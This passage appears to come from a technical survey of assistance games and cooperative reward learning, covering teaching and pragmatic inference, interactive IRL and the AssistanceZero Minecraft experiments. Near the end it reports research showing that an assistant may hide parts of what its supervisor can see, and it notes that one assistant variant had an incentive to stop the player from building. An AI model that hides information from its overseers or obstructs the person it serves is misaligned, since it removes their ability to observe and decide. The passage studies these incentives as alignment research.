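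The players also need the same prior, because the best code depends on it. Suppose the supervisor has reward A with probability 0.8. Without a signal, the learner presses E in the rewired building and gets an average reward of 2.22. A code would raise this by 0.55, to 2.77, before subtracting the reward the supervisor gives up to signal. If W means that she cares about the room, she gives up reward only one time in five, and the average loss is 0.28, which is less than the code gains. If W means that she cares about the button, the average loss is 1.11, twice what the code gains. If the probabilities are reversed, the second code is better. Two players with different priors could therefore each correctly work out the best code for their own prior and choose opposite codes.

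Finally, both have to know what the learner will do later. A supervisor who doesn't know that the electrician is coming has no reason to give up reward to send a signal, since the learner would press E in the old building under either reward. The learner has to know that she has heard about the rewiring, or it can't conclude anything from her not pressing W.

Players who meet often enough can develop a code as they play. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do this without any prior agreement between the players. The guarantees improve if the players start with a shared table that translates sequences of the supervisor's actions into policies for the learner. Cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth then takes about 100 times as many rounds, instead of about 10,000 times as many. Both results assume that the learner sees the reward after every round, which it doesn't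 in a CIRL game.

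## Supervisors who teach and learners who expect to be taught

The codes in the previous section work only if both players know them. People rarely agree on a code before a demonstration, yet the learner often understands what the demonstrator means to convey. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook who makes sure an observer sees her wash her hands thoroughly after handling raw chicken. The observer can infer that raw meat shouldn't touch the other food. Cognitive scientists and roboticists model such exchanges as a few steps of reasoning, in which each party responds to a simple model of the other.

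### Literal, pedagogic and pragmatic

Let $d$ be a demonstration, $R(d)$ its total reward under reward function $R$, and $P(R)$ the learner's prior. The steps are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{literal supervisor:}\quad & S_0(d \mid R) \propto e^{R(d)} \\
\text{literal learner:}\quad & L_0(R \mid d) \propto S_0(d \mid R)\,P(R) \\
\text{pedagogic supervisor:}\quad & S_1(d \mid R) \propto L_0(R \mid d)^{\alpha} \\
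\text{pragmatic learner:}\quad & L_1(R \mid d) \propto S_1(d \mid R)\,P(R)
\end{aligned}$$

A literal supervisor does the task as if nobody were watching, and a literal learner applies Bayes' rule on that assumption. A pedagogic supervisor favours demonstrations that lead the literal learner to the true reward function, and the parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly she favours them. At $\alpha = 0$ she picks demonstrations at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the probability that she picks the most informative one approaches 1. A pragmatic learner applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the supervisor is pedagogic.

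*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* illustrates the steps with a walker and a lawn. The learner knows the pavement is always allowed and wants to find out whether the grass is too. It initially considers this 50% likely. If the grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, so a literal supervisor takes each half the time. If the grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement.

Suppose the learner sees her take the pavement. This is twice as likely if the grass is forbidden, so a literal learner lowers the probability that it is allowed to 1/3. A pedagogic supervisor who may walk on the grass knows that doing so would raise this probability to 1, while the pavement would lower it to 1/3. With $\alpha = 1$ she chooses each route in proportion to these probabilities, so she takes the grass three times out of four. A pragmatic learner therefore considers the pavement four times as likely if the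 grass is forbidden, and lowers the probability that it is allowed to 1/5. If it expects her always to choose the most informative route, it lowers the probability to zero.

The steps could continue with a supervisor who teaches the pragmatic learner and a learner who expects such teaching. In this example, two more rounds with $\alpha = 1$ lower the probability to 1/7 and then 1/9.

### What simulated teachers achieve

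Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching helps a learner that doesn't expect it. In their experiment, a simulated supervisor steers a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. Halfway through the run, the learner takes over from a random cell. The reward of a cell is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 bell-shaped features, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The learner infers the weights using maximum entropy IRL.

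An expert supervisor simply collects as much reward as she can. Computing the best possible lesson would take too long, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it using the fact that this learner matches features. If $\phi(\tau)$ stands for the feature counts of a path $\tau$, and $\phi_\theta$ for the counts the learner would expect from someone with the true weights $\theta$, the instructive supervisor takes the path

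$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \; \theta\cdot\phi(\tau) - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

The first term is her reward, and the second penalises paths that would give the learner a wrong impression. The weight $\eta$ sets the balance between them.

On a map with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the best cell and stayed there, so the learner found out little except where the highest reward was. The instructive supervisor visited both areas, and the learner's estimate was much closer to the truth. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret than expert ones. They also led to more accurate estimates of the weights and of the behaviour those weights predict. For the weights and the predicted behaviour, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because fewer features are easier to teach.

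Regret also depended on how consistent the learner expected the supervisor to be, and it was lowest when the learner expected a moderate amount of noise. In the two rooms, for example, a supervisor can convey how much better E is by how often she presses it. To a learner that expects an entropy weight of 1, pressing E 80% of the time means that E is better by 1.39, and 95% means 2.94. If the learner expects her to press at random, neither frequency means anything. If it expects near-perfect behaviour, it predicts that she will almost always press E whether E is better by 3 or by 30, so she can't show the difference.

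In a CIRL game the learner can adapt to the teaching as well. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, model a supervisor who sees the learner's action $u$ and then chooses her own action $a$ by a softmax:

$$\pi(a \mid s,b,u;\theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,b,a,u;\theta)}, \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi(a \mid s,b,u;\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

Here $b$ is the learner's belief, and a higher $\beta$ means a more consistent supervisor. Unlike the supervisor in the four steps above, who values the learner's belief for its own sake, she teaches only as far as it makes the learner more helpful, because her action value $Q$ is the reward the pair can expect. The definition is circular, since $Q$ depends on how the learner will interpret her action, and that interpretation depends on $Q$. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, a way of acting and a way of interpreting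 that fit each other, and compute it backwards from the last step.

The experiment tested the method in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start. The supervisor and learner succeed if they cook the recipe the supervisor wants. The table compares this pair with a pair made up of an expert supervisor and an IRL learner.

| Supervisor's consistency | Expert and IRL learner | Pedagogic supervisor and pragmatic learner |
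|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| perfect | 71% | 100% |

At $\beta = 1$ the supervisor makes so many mistakes that the learner can hardly recognise a signal. At $\beta = 2.5$ the second pair already does about as well as a perfect expert paired with an IRL learner. In a smaller example with two recipes, the supervisor takes the same actions in both pairs, so the whole gain comes from how the learner interprets them. The supervisor waits instead of adding spinach, and only the pragmatic learner concludes that she wants soup and not salad.

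All these supervisors were programs, and in the kitchen task each learner had the correct model of its supervisor. The results therefore show how much teaching can help if people teach as the model predicts.

### How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

Ho and colleagues compared people who did a task with people who showed it to someone else. In their first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other half had a partner who didn't know which goal was right, and earned a bonus based on how well the partner did after watching them.

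Reaching a goal reveals which one it is, but for two of the goals, some routes rule out the alternatives earlier than others. People who were teaching took one of these earlier-revealing routes in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who weren't teaching. On the way to the third goal, the teachers swerved more often than the non-teachers, which the model hadn't predicted.

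The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe. Everyone knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own walk. The teachers also earned whatever points their partner would win on a different grid.

People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. The teachers made detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and walked back and forth between safe tiles. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, and the others 0.10 times. Both groups won about the same number of points. A standard IRL algorithm with no model of teaching generally inferred the rewards better from the teachers' walks.

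People will also take risks to teach. In a later experiment, reported in *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), some tiles could carry a player over the next one. These jumps usually worked on some grids and usually failed on others. People who had to show a partner which kind of grid they were on jumped more often, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on a tile that would make them lose 10 points. A risky jump is informative because players would try it only if they expected it to work, but an observer can draw that conclusion only by thinking about the player's intentions.

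The same study tested human learners on the tile demonstrations. Only some observers were told that the walker was trying to communicate. Watching a teacher's walk multiplied the odds of judging a colour correctly by about 1.5, while being told that the walker was communicating had a clearly smaller effect, multiplying them by about 1.14. In the jumping task, what observers were told about the player's intentions made no detectable difference.

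### When the learner is wrong about whether she is teaching

A designer rarely knows whether a supervisor will teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* ranks the four pairings of a supervisor who does or does not teach with a learner who does or does not expect to be taught. The lawn example illustrates the ranking. The learner's score is the squared difference between the probability it gives to "the grass is allowed" and the truth (1 if allowed, 0 if not), averaged over both cases.

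| Supervisor | Learner | Average error, $\alpha = 1$ | Average error, perfect teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | pragmatic | 0.100 | 0 |
| pedagogic | literal | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| literal | literal | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| literal | pragmatic | 0.180 | 0.250 |

The order is the same, apart from ties, in every game with a shared payoff. The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pragmatic learner is the best response to a pedagogic supervisor. The second does at least as well as the third because a supervisor who teaches changes her behaviour only in ways that help a literal learner. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal learner is the best response to a literal supervisor. The proof doesn't require the supervisor to teach optimally, only that her teaching does at least as well with a literal learner as not teaching.

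A learner that expects teaching where there is none therefore does worse than one that misses teaching that is there. But these two cases involve different supervisors, and the designer can choose only the learner. Both learners do worst with a literal supervisor, and the pragmatic learner then does at least as badly as the literal one, so its worst case is no better. Which learner does better on average depends on the share of supervisors who teach. On the lawn, the pragmatic learner has the lower average error if more than 55% of supervisors teach with $\alpha = 1$, or more than 60% if they teach perfectly.

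In the same paper, Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the walks from the coloured-tile experiment, using models and parameters from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues. Each learner had to guess which of the eight reward functions was true. When simulated teachers followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one. With real people, the literal learner did slightly better even when the people were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

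One reason is that people who mean to teach don't all do it the same way. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. In simulation, such a mixture of teachers lowered the pragmatic learner's accuracy by ten percentage points, to 90%, and hardly affected the literal learner's. But at 90% the pragmatic learner would still have been ahead of the literal learner, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan couldn't identify.

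A model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic learner a mixed model that fitted the teachers much better, but the learner's guesses didn't improve. They also prove that a model that predicts better can lead to worse inference. Suppose supervisors with reward function 1 choose action $x$ twice and $y$ once, and supervisors with reward function 2 choose $y$ twice and $z$ four times. One model has the right frequencies for both kinds of supervisor. Another differs only for reward function 2, where it gives $y$ a probability of 2/3 and $z$ a probability of 1/3, instead of 1/3 and 2/3. The first model makes the nine observed actions four times as probable. But $x$ and $z$ each reveal the reward function under both models, so only $y$ is ambiguous, and $y$ came from reward function 2 twice as often as from reward function 1. If the learner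 considers the two reward functions equally likely beforehand, it will correctly infer from $y$ that reward function 2 is twice as likely if it uses the second model, but will still consider them equally likely if it uses the first.

These results are stronger evidence against one particular model of teaching than against expecting to be taught at all. Human observers who were told that a walker was communicating did slightly better, and the study found no sign that this hurt them when the walker was just doing the task. But the evidence on both sides is narrow, because the tile results in all of these studies come from the walks of the same 58 people on one small grid. Only 29 of them were teaching, and they believed their pupil was a person, not a machine.

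A learner could also infer from the demonstration whether the supervisor is teaching. *Communication in Action* includes such a learner. The learner assigned the teachers' walks a higher probability of being intentional lessons than the other walks, and inferred the rewards better from them.

### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan with a different argument for the pragmatic learner, which is that it gives the supervisor more control. In the block game from the previous section, someone who wants the first shape has to start at the side, while someone who wants the second can start at the side or on top. If the literal learner's prior for the first shape is $b$, then after a block at the side its belief is at most

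$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

even if it assumes that she never makes a mistake. This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. The learner then completes the second shape whatever she does.

Suppose each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, and the prior for the first shape is 1/4. Averaged over what the supervisor might want, a literal learner and a supervisor who makes no mistakes earn 1.5, whether or not she teaches. With a pragmatic learner, they earn 2 if she teaches and 1.25 if she doesn't. These figures agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking, but here the pragmatic learner is the better choice if more than a third of supervisors teach. A supervisor who wants the second shape can also adapt to the pragmatic learner, by starting on top next time if she sees it misread a block at the side. A supervisor who wants the first shape can do nothing to get it from the literal learner.

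Under their guarantee, described in the previous section, one round of reasoning is enough if every goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions. For each action the supervisor could take, it computes what a literal learner would believe and how that learner, with occasional mistakes, would respond. It then finds the supervisor's best actions for each goal. The game fails the test if one action is best for two goals, or if a signal earns the pair less than they could earn if the learner already knew the goal. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

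The guarantee holds for a supervisor who is perfectly consistent but plans for a learner that isn't. If she expected a literal learner that makes no mistakes, she would foresee that it completes the second shape after either block. A supervisor who wants that shape would then have no reason to prefer the top, and the signal would disappear. With a prior of 1/4, she expects to earn 0.56 more by starting on top if the learner's consistency coefficient is 1, but only 0.04 more if it is 10.

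Such small differences matter because real supervisors are not perfectly consistent. If the learner's and supervisor's coefficients are both 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic learner's probability for the first shape only to about 0.40, no higher than the literal learner's limit. If the supervisor's coefficient is 5, the probability rises to 0.86, and if it is 10, to 0.99. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulations of this block game, with a range of priors and levels of consistency. They therefore did not test whether people would send the signals the method relies on, which was the difficulty in Milli and Dragan's data.

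### Telling rewards A and B apart by teaching

This kind of reasoning can't distinguish reward A (the supervisor likes the button) from reward B (she likes the east room) in the original two rooms, because literal supervisors with either reward behave the same way. Further steps of reasoning don't help, and the players can separate the two rewards there only if they have agreed on a code.

A deadline gives the reasoning a starting point. Suppose the supervisor makes no mistakes, presses twice and goes home, and the learner then takes over in the west room of the rewired building. On her last press she chooses E under reward A but is indifferent under reward B, since the next room no longer matters. A literal learner that starts with both rewards equally likely and sees her press E gives reward A a probability of 2/3. A supervisor with reward B can avoid misleading the learner by pressing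 W, which loses her no reward and which nobody with reward A would do. A pragmatic learner expects this, so it can identify her reward from a single press.

The same expectation misleads the learner if the supervisor isn't teaching. A literal supervisor with reward B presses E on her last press half the time. When she does, the pragmatic learner is certain that she has reward A, and it loses her 2.77 by always pressing the wrong button in the rewired building.

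A literal learner can also misread a teacher, and more data may not correct the mistake. Suppose the learner considers every possible reward function, expects a softly optimal supervisor, and watches many such runs. A teaching supervisor with reward B chooses W for 95% of her last presses. The learner concludes that pressing E is worth 2.94 less to her than pressing W, although she is indifferent between the buttons, and each further run makes it more confident. To avoid this mistake, the learner would have to know her teaching rule, which is part of her planner. If it has to infer that rule along with her reward, it faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since she could be pressing W either because she dislikes E or to tell the learner about the room.

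## Learners that act while they learn

Until now the learner could not change the building. Suppose it controls a switch that crosses the wires, so that W leads east and E leads west when the switch is on. The supervisor can see the switch. After a long record with the switch off, the learner still can't tell reward A (she likes pressing E) from reward B (she likes being in the east room). It turns the switch on and watches ten presses. As in the rewired building, she presses E 80% of the time under A and W 80% of the time under B. If the learner chooses the reward that matches the button she presses more often, it is right about 97% of the time.

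The experiment doesn't reduce what she can earn under either reward, because with A the wiring doesn't matter to her and with B she can still reach the east room by pressing W. But suppose she gets 0.69 for each press of E and 1.39 for each step in the east room, which also fits the old record. With the switch off, a supervisor who starts in the west room and makes no mistakes earns 2.77 by pressing E every time. With the switch left on, she can get the reward for pressing E or the reward for being in the east room, but not both, so she earns 1.39. A learner that shares the task therefore has to weigh what it would learn from an experiment against the reward she would lose.

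### Committing first and watching the response

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study the general form of this arrangement. The two players share a reward that depends only on the state, and they act at the same time over a series of episodes. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy $\pi^L$. The supervisor sees this policy and responds with her own. A game with this order of moves is a Stackelberg game.

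Once the learner has committed, she faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If $a$ is her action and $u$ the learner's, its transition probabilities are

$$P_{\pi^L}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_u \pi^L(u \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,u)$$

The learner designs the supervisor's environment by choosing $\pi^L$. If the supervisor responds perfectly and the learner sees her whole policy, each response gives the inequalities used in the widest-margin method. Each new episode adds more inequalities on the same reward, so the set of feasible rewards can shrink but not grow.

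How far it shrinks depends on the learner's influence. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the learner can produce any transition probabilities, there is some policy to which her response fits only the true reward, up to adding a constant or rescaling. The gambles described earlier show how this can happen. One button keeps her in her room, and the other sends her to the best room with probability $q$ and otherwise to the worst. If the learner sets $q$ in every room equal to that room's reward, on a scale from 0 for the worst room to 1 for the best, she is indifferent everywhere. When she then uses both buttons in every room, the learner knows every reward exactly.

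But the learner would already have to know the rewards to set those probabilities. The theorem lets it check a guess in one episode, but it still needs a way to find a guess to check. Kleine Büning and colleagues propose an algorithm that picks a reward from the feasible set using a random objective, computes the best joint plan for that reward, commits to the learner's half of the plan and adds the supervisor's response to the constraints. Joint planning is enough here because a perfect supervisor will carry out the other half.

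They prove that the average regret per episode goes to zero under two conditions. First, whenever a plan is best for some candidate reward but not for the true one, the supervisor must have a best response to it that would be a mistake under the candidate, so that her behavior can rule the candidate out. Second, she must choose at random between equally good policies. The result doesn't include a rate of convergence, so the learner can't use it to work out how many episodes it will need.

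The condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose the learner alone sets the heating, and the temperature affects how happy the supervisor is but not what she does. Her presses are the same whether she likes the building warm or cold, so they never rule out the wrong preference, and the learner can set the heating wrong forever.

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the algorithm in a maze, where a cart moves on a 7 by 7 grid with locked doors between the cells. At each step, the learner unlocks two of the doors around the cart and the supervisor tries to move it through one. They collect three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3, and only the supervisor knows where these are. After a few episodes, the learner had much lower regret than one that applied the widest-margin method to her response to the first, randomly chosen policy. When the simulated supervisor made mistakes and the learner saw only single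 runs, more runs in the first maze improved its estimate, but runs in new mazes improved it much more. In all these tests, the supervisor knew the learner's complete rule for unlocking doors before she moved, which is a lot to expect of a person. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave for later work the case in which she sees only the learner's actions.

Planning is also harder when the supervisor makes mistakes. Suppose she is at a fork between a branch worth 2 and a branch worth 1 if the learner helps her there, or 0 if it doesn't. She is Boltzmann-rational, with differences in action value measured in the same units as before. If the learner commits to helping, she takes the worse branch 27% of the time and gets 1.73 on average. If it commits to not helping, she takes that branch only 12% of the time and gets 1.76. Not helping is therefore better when she starts at the fork, but much worse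 when she starts in the worse branch. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that with such supervisors there may be no commitment that is best from every starting state. Standard planning methods require one, so the researchers offer approximate methods instead.

### A reward that only has to predict responses

A learner often doesn't need the whole reward function. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, ask only for a reward that leads to good decisions when the other player adapts. In their games the players have separate rewards. A leader, such as a ranger protecting wildlife, commits to a mixture of actions $\mu$, and a follower, such as a poacher, responds. The leader knows its own reward and has to infer the follower's reward $r_2$. The follower is softly optimal and takes action $b$ with probability

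$$\nu_\mu(b) \propto \exp\Bigl(\eta \sum_a \mu(a)\,r_2(a,b)\Bigr)$$

where a higher $\eta$ means more consistent choices. Bergerault and colleagues measure success by the leader's shortfall. The leader computes the best policy against a follower with the inferred reward, and the shortfall is how much less this policy earns against the real follower than the best policy would.

Suppose the poacher can go north or south, $\eta$ is 1, and game in the north is worth 1 more to him. Meeting the ranger lowers his reward by an unknown amount $f$. If the ranger always splits her patrols evenly, the risk is the same in both places and he goes north 73% of the time whatever $f$ is. If $f$ is 0, she should always patrol the north and will meet him 73% of the time. If $f$ is 5, that policy would keep him out of the north almost completely and she would meet him 2% of the time, compared with 51% under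 a nearly even split. Watching him for another year under the even split wouldn't tell her whether $f$ is 0 or 5. She could find out by patrolling the north 80% of the time for a while, because he would then go there 73% of the time if $f$ is 0 and 12% if it is 5.

If she also didn't know how much more the north is worth to him, she would have to try more than one way of patrolling, because one observed split can't determine two numbers. Bergerault and colleagues prove that there are games in which no fixed leader policy lets a learner guarantee a small shortfall, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm repeatedly fits the follower's reward by maximum likelihood, then commits to the policy whose response should be most informative where the estimate is least certain. After $K$ responses the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four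 times as many responses. No method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with $\eta$ and with the size of the rewards, because a very consistent follower almost never takes the worse actions, and the learner needs to see them to estimate how much worse they are.

In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative tested, including methods that observed the players at a precomputed equilibrium. The theory covers games in which each player moves once and the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

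The weaker aim is enough for a ranger, who already knows what she wants and needs the poacher's reward only to predict what he will do. A learner that serves the supervisor needs more, because the supervisor's reward is also the learner's objective. In the heating example, the learner can predict the supervisor's responses perfectly and still not know which temperature to choose.

### One process instead of two

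In most reward learning, the learner first collects data and settles on a reward, then acts on it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and others, 2020) argues that a learner should learn the reward and act in a single process, as it would in an assistance game. In one of its examples, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and can't answer questions. The robot doesn't know which filling she likes, but it can make the crust now, since every pie needs one, and ask about the filling when she is home. It needs to learn how she wants spoiled food thrown out only if an ingredient has spoiled.

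An example with invented numbers illustrates the gain. Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and she comes home after two hours. A pie with the right filling is worth 1 to her, any other is worth nothing, and each hour of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. A robot that finishes learning before it acts has the pie ready after four hours, for a value of 0.66. One that makes the crust while it waits is done after three, for 0.73. One that guesses among three fillings is done after two, for an expected value of 0.27. Suppose also that each question lowers the value by 0.05 and ingredients are spoiled one time in ten. Asking about disposal in advance then lowers the value by 0.05 every time, while asking only when ingredients are spoiled lowers it by 0.005 on average.

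A learner that can ask questions at any time could still ask them all before acting, so its best plan is at least as good as the best plan that finishes asking before it acts. Usually it is better, because the learner can put off questions it may never need to ask and choose actions that are good under every reward it still considers possible. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies this to advice. Its assistant infers a person's reward and biases while advising them, so it reduces the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

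The argument compares optimal plans, but a learner first has to find one. In the pie example, a designer could write down "crust, question, filling" and get the same result from a robot with two phases. A single process is worth the extra planning in tasks where nobody can work out the right order in advance, but those are also the tasks where planning is hardest. Separate phases also have the practical advantage of producing a reward function that people can inspect and test before anything acts on it.

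### Building a house together

The game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ reward parameters mentioned earlier comes from *AssistanceZero* and is based on the block-building game Minecraft. A player sees the plan of a house and an assistant doesn't. Both can move, place blocks and break them in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, with more than 20,000 possible actions each. The pair earns 1 for a correct action and loses 1 for an incorrect one. Like the robot making the crust, the assistant can start early on jobs that require little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundation. It needs to know much more about the plan to add the final decorations.

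If the player's policy is fixed, the assistant's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process in which the plan is hidden. The first attempt used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. The assistant could build a house when it knew the plan, but it hardly helped when it had to assist the player. Its rewards depended on the player's actions as well as its own, and even sensible guesses about the plan were often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

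The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the plan from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating many possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero requires information about each move's outcome and reward that is not available to the assistant. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs at each position, what the player will do next, the assistant's best action and the reward still to come, and uses these predictions in its simulations. Once trained, the assistant did just as well without the simulations, so its advantage over PPO comes from the training and not from extra computation when choosing an action.

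The assistant also needs a simulated player to train with. Two simulated players that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people built 25%. Players trained to copy 18 recorded sessions from five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The best compromise added some lookahead to the copying. Training with this player relies on a planner fitted to people's behaviour, which avoids the worst errors of an assumed planner but covers only the habits of those five people.

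The table shows results on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training. Supervised fine-tuning, the second approach in the table, trains a network first to predict what players do and then to imitate an expert human assistant, much as developers train a chatbot on examples of good answers.

| Simulated player | Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
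|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies people | none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| copies people | best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| copies people | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| copies and looks ahead | none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| copies and looks ahead | supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| copies and looks ahead | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In one study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with a fine-tuned assistant and with an expert human, in random order. On average, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built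 the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest itself.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn while acting in a large game, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual ways of training assistants. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, and the study didn't include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on people's ratings, because it is hard to apply to single moves in a building game. The simulated player also never adapts to the assistant or deliberately teaches it, so the algorithm finds a strategy only for the assistant, not for the player.

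Some PPO assistants earned points only for blocks they placed themselves, a change meant to make the rewards less noisy. *AssistanceZero* notes that such an assistant could have an incentive to stop the player from building so that it can place the blocks itself. The paper also outlines how the method might apply to chatbots, with messages as actions and a second language model playing the user, but doesn't test this.

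Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reduce the computation by having the robot plan as if all its uncertainty about the goal will be gone after the present step. This assumption is too optimistic in most problems, and it gives the robot no reason to plan a question for later. In games where one action by the supervisor does reveal her goal, the assumption is correct and doesn't make the robot's plan any worse.

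### Guarantees when both players learn

Results in one building game can't show how well an assistant will do in another, but the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues come with a guarantee, the 63% described earlier, for every game of the kind they study. Two players who learn separately can keep adjusting to each other without ever settling on a common code. The algorithms avoid this problem by giving most of the work to the supervisor. In each round she computes what a single planner who knew all her earlier preferences would have both players do, and she plays her part. This plan rarely changes, and the learner uses any standard method that can follow slow changes. The pair's total shortfall is then at most the planner's own shortfall plus what the learner loses while it catches up after each change.

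No real user would run such an algorithm, so the guarantee is more useful for two cooperating programs than for a person with an assistant. It also requires that the user's preferences not depend on what the learner does, though they may change from round to round. This excludes someone who tries a dish because an assistant suggested it and then comes to like it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can depend on the learner's actions.

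### When a helpful learner hides something

In all these games, both players see the whole state apart from the reward. Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* and find that even an optimal learner may interfere with what the supervisor sees. This is surprising because having more information can never hurt someone who decides alone and makes no mistakes. Small examples show how it can hurt when there is a second player or when the supervisor makes mistakes.

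Suppose the supervisor likes either the red or the green button, and her favourite is worth 1 more to her. Today one of the two, chosen at random, also carries a bonus of 3, and a display shows which. She presses once, and the learner then presses ten times for her on a day without a bonus. If she thinks only about her own press, she follows the display and earns 3.5 on average, but the learner finds out nothing about her favourite, so its presses earn her only 5 on average. If the learner covers the display, she presses her favourite, and the learner finds out which button she likes. Her own press then earns only 2.5 on average, but the learner's presses earn her 10.

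The learner has no reason to cover the display if the supervisor can tell it her favourite. It also gains nothing by covering the display if she takes its later work into account, because she can then press her favourite with the display in full view, and both players earn the same as before.

The learner can also cover something to send a message. If only the learner can see that button E is broken, and it has no other way to tell the supervisor, the two could agree that a covered clock means "don't press E". The supervisor can then no longer see the time, but the warning is more useful to her.

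Her mistakes can give the learner another reason to cover the display. Suppose red is better than green by either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and the display shows which. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she presses green 12% of the time when the gap is 2 and almost never when it is 8, so she loses 0.12 on average. With the display covered, she treats the gap as 5, presses green less than 1% of the time and loses 0.03. This reason holds only if the learner is right about how she makes mistakes. If she is more careful than it assumes, and green is sometimes the better button, she needs the display to avoid pressing the wrong one.

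## What the learner does with uncertainty that observation cannot remove

Experiments and questions only help a learner that has time for them. Suppose the electrician crosses the wires overnight, and the learner has to take over in the west room the next morning with only its long record of the old building. Bayes' rule gives its odds between reward B (the supervisor likes being in the east room) and reward A (she likes pressing E):

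$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{data})}{P(A \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, B)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, A)}$$

In the old building she presses E with probability 0.8 and W with probability 0.2 under both rewards, so every factor in the product is 1 and the odds don't change. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out the same effect in their block game, where the learner learns nothing from the supervisor's first block because she has to start with a block whichever shape she wants.

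The learner expects no further information, so it maximises the mean reward. If it gives B a probability of $p$, going east and staying there is worth $2.77p$ in all, and staying in the west room and pressing E is worth $2.77(1-p)$. It therefore goes east if $p > 0.5$ and stays west if $p < 0.5$. At $p = 0.51$ it behaves as if it were certain of B, so a supervisor with reward A gets no reward from it, however long it has watched her.

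The prior determines whether the learner goes east, and a designer may not notice this. Suppose the learner considers every reward function that fits the old record. Each gives $x$ for each step in the east room and $1.39 - x/2$ for each press of E, so the learner should go east if the mean of $x$ is above 1.39. A designer who only means that rewards are probably small might give both payoffs the same bell-curve prior centred on zero. Among the rewards that fit the record, the mean of $x$ is then 0.55, so the learner stays in the west room.

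### A motive, a means and a guarantee

In the cooperative game, the factors in the product can differ from 1, because the supervisor can choose her presses based on what the learner will conclude from them. This solves the problem only if she has a motive to inform the learner and a means of doing so, and the learner understands her.

The paperclip game proves that a supervisor can gain more by informing the learner than by giving an expert demonstration. But in the two rooms, some supervisors did better by staying silent.

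The supervisor can inform the learner through her actions only if the environment gives her at least two that the learner can tell apart. The definition of the game does not guarantee this. If the building had only one button, she would still have a reason to inform the learner but no way to do it.

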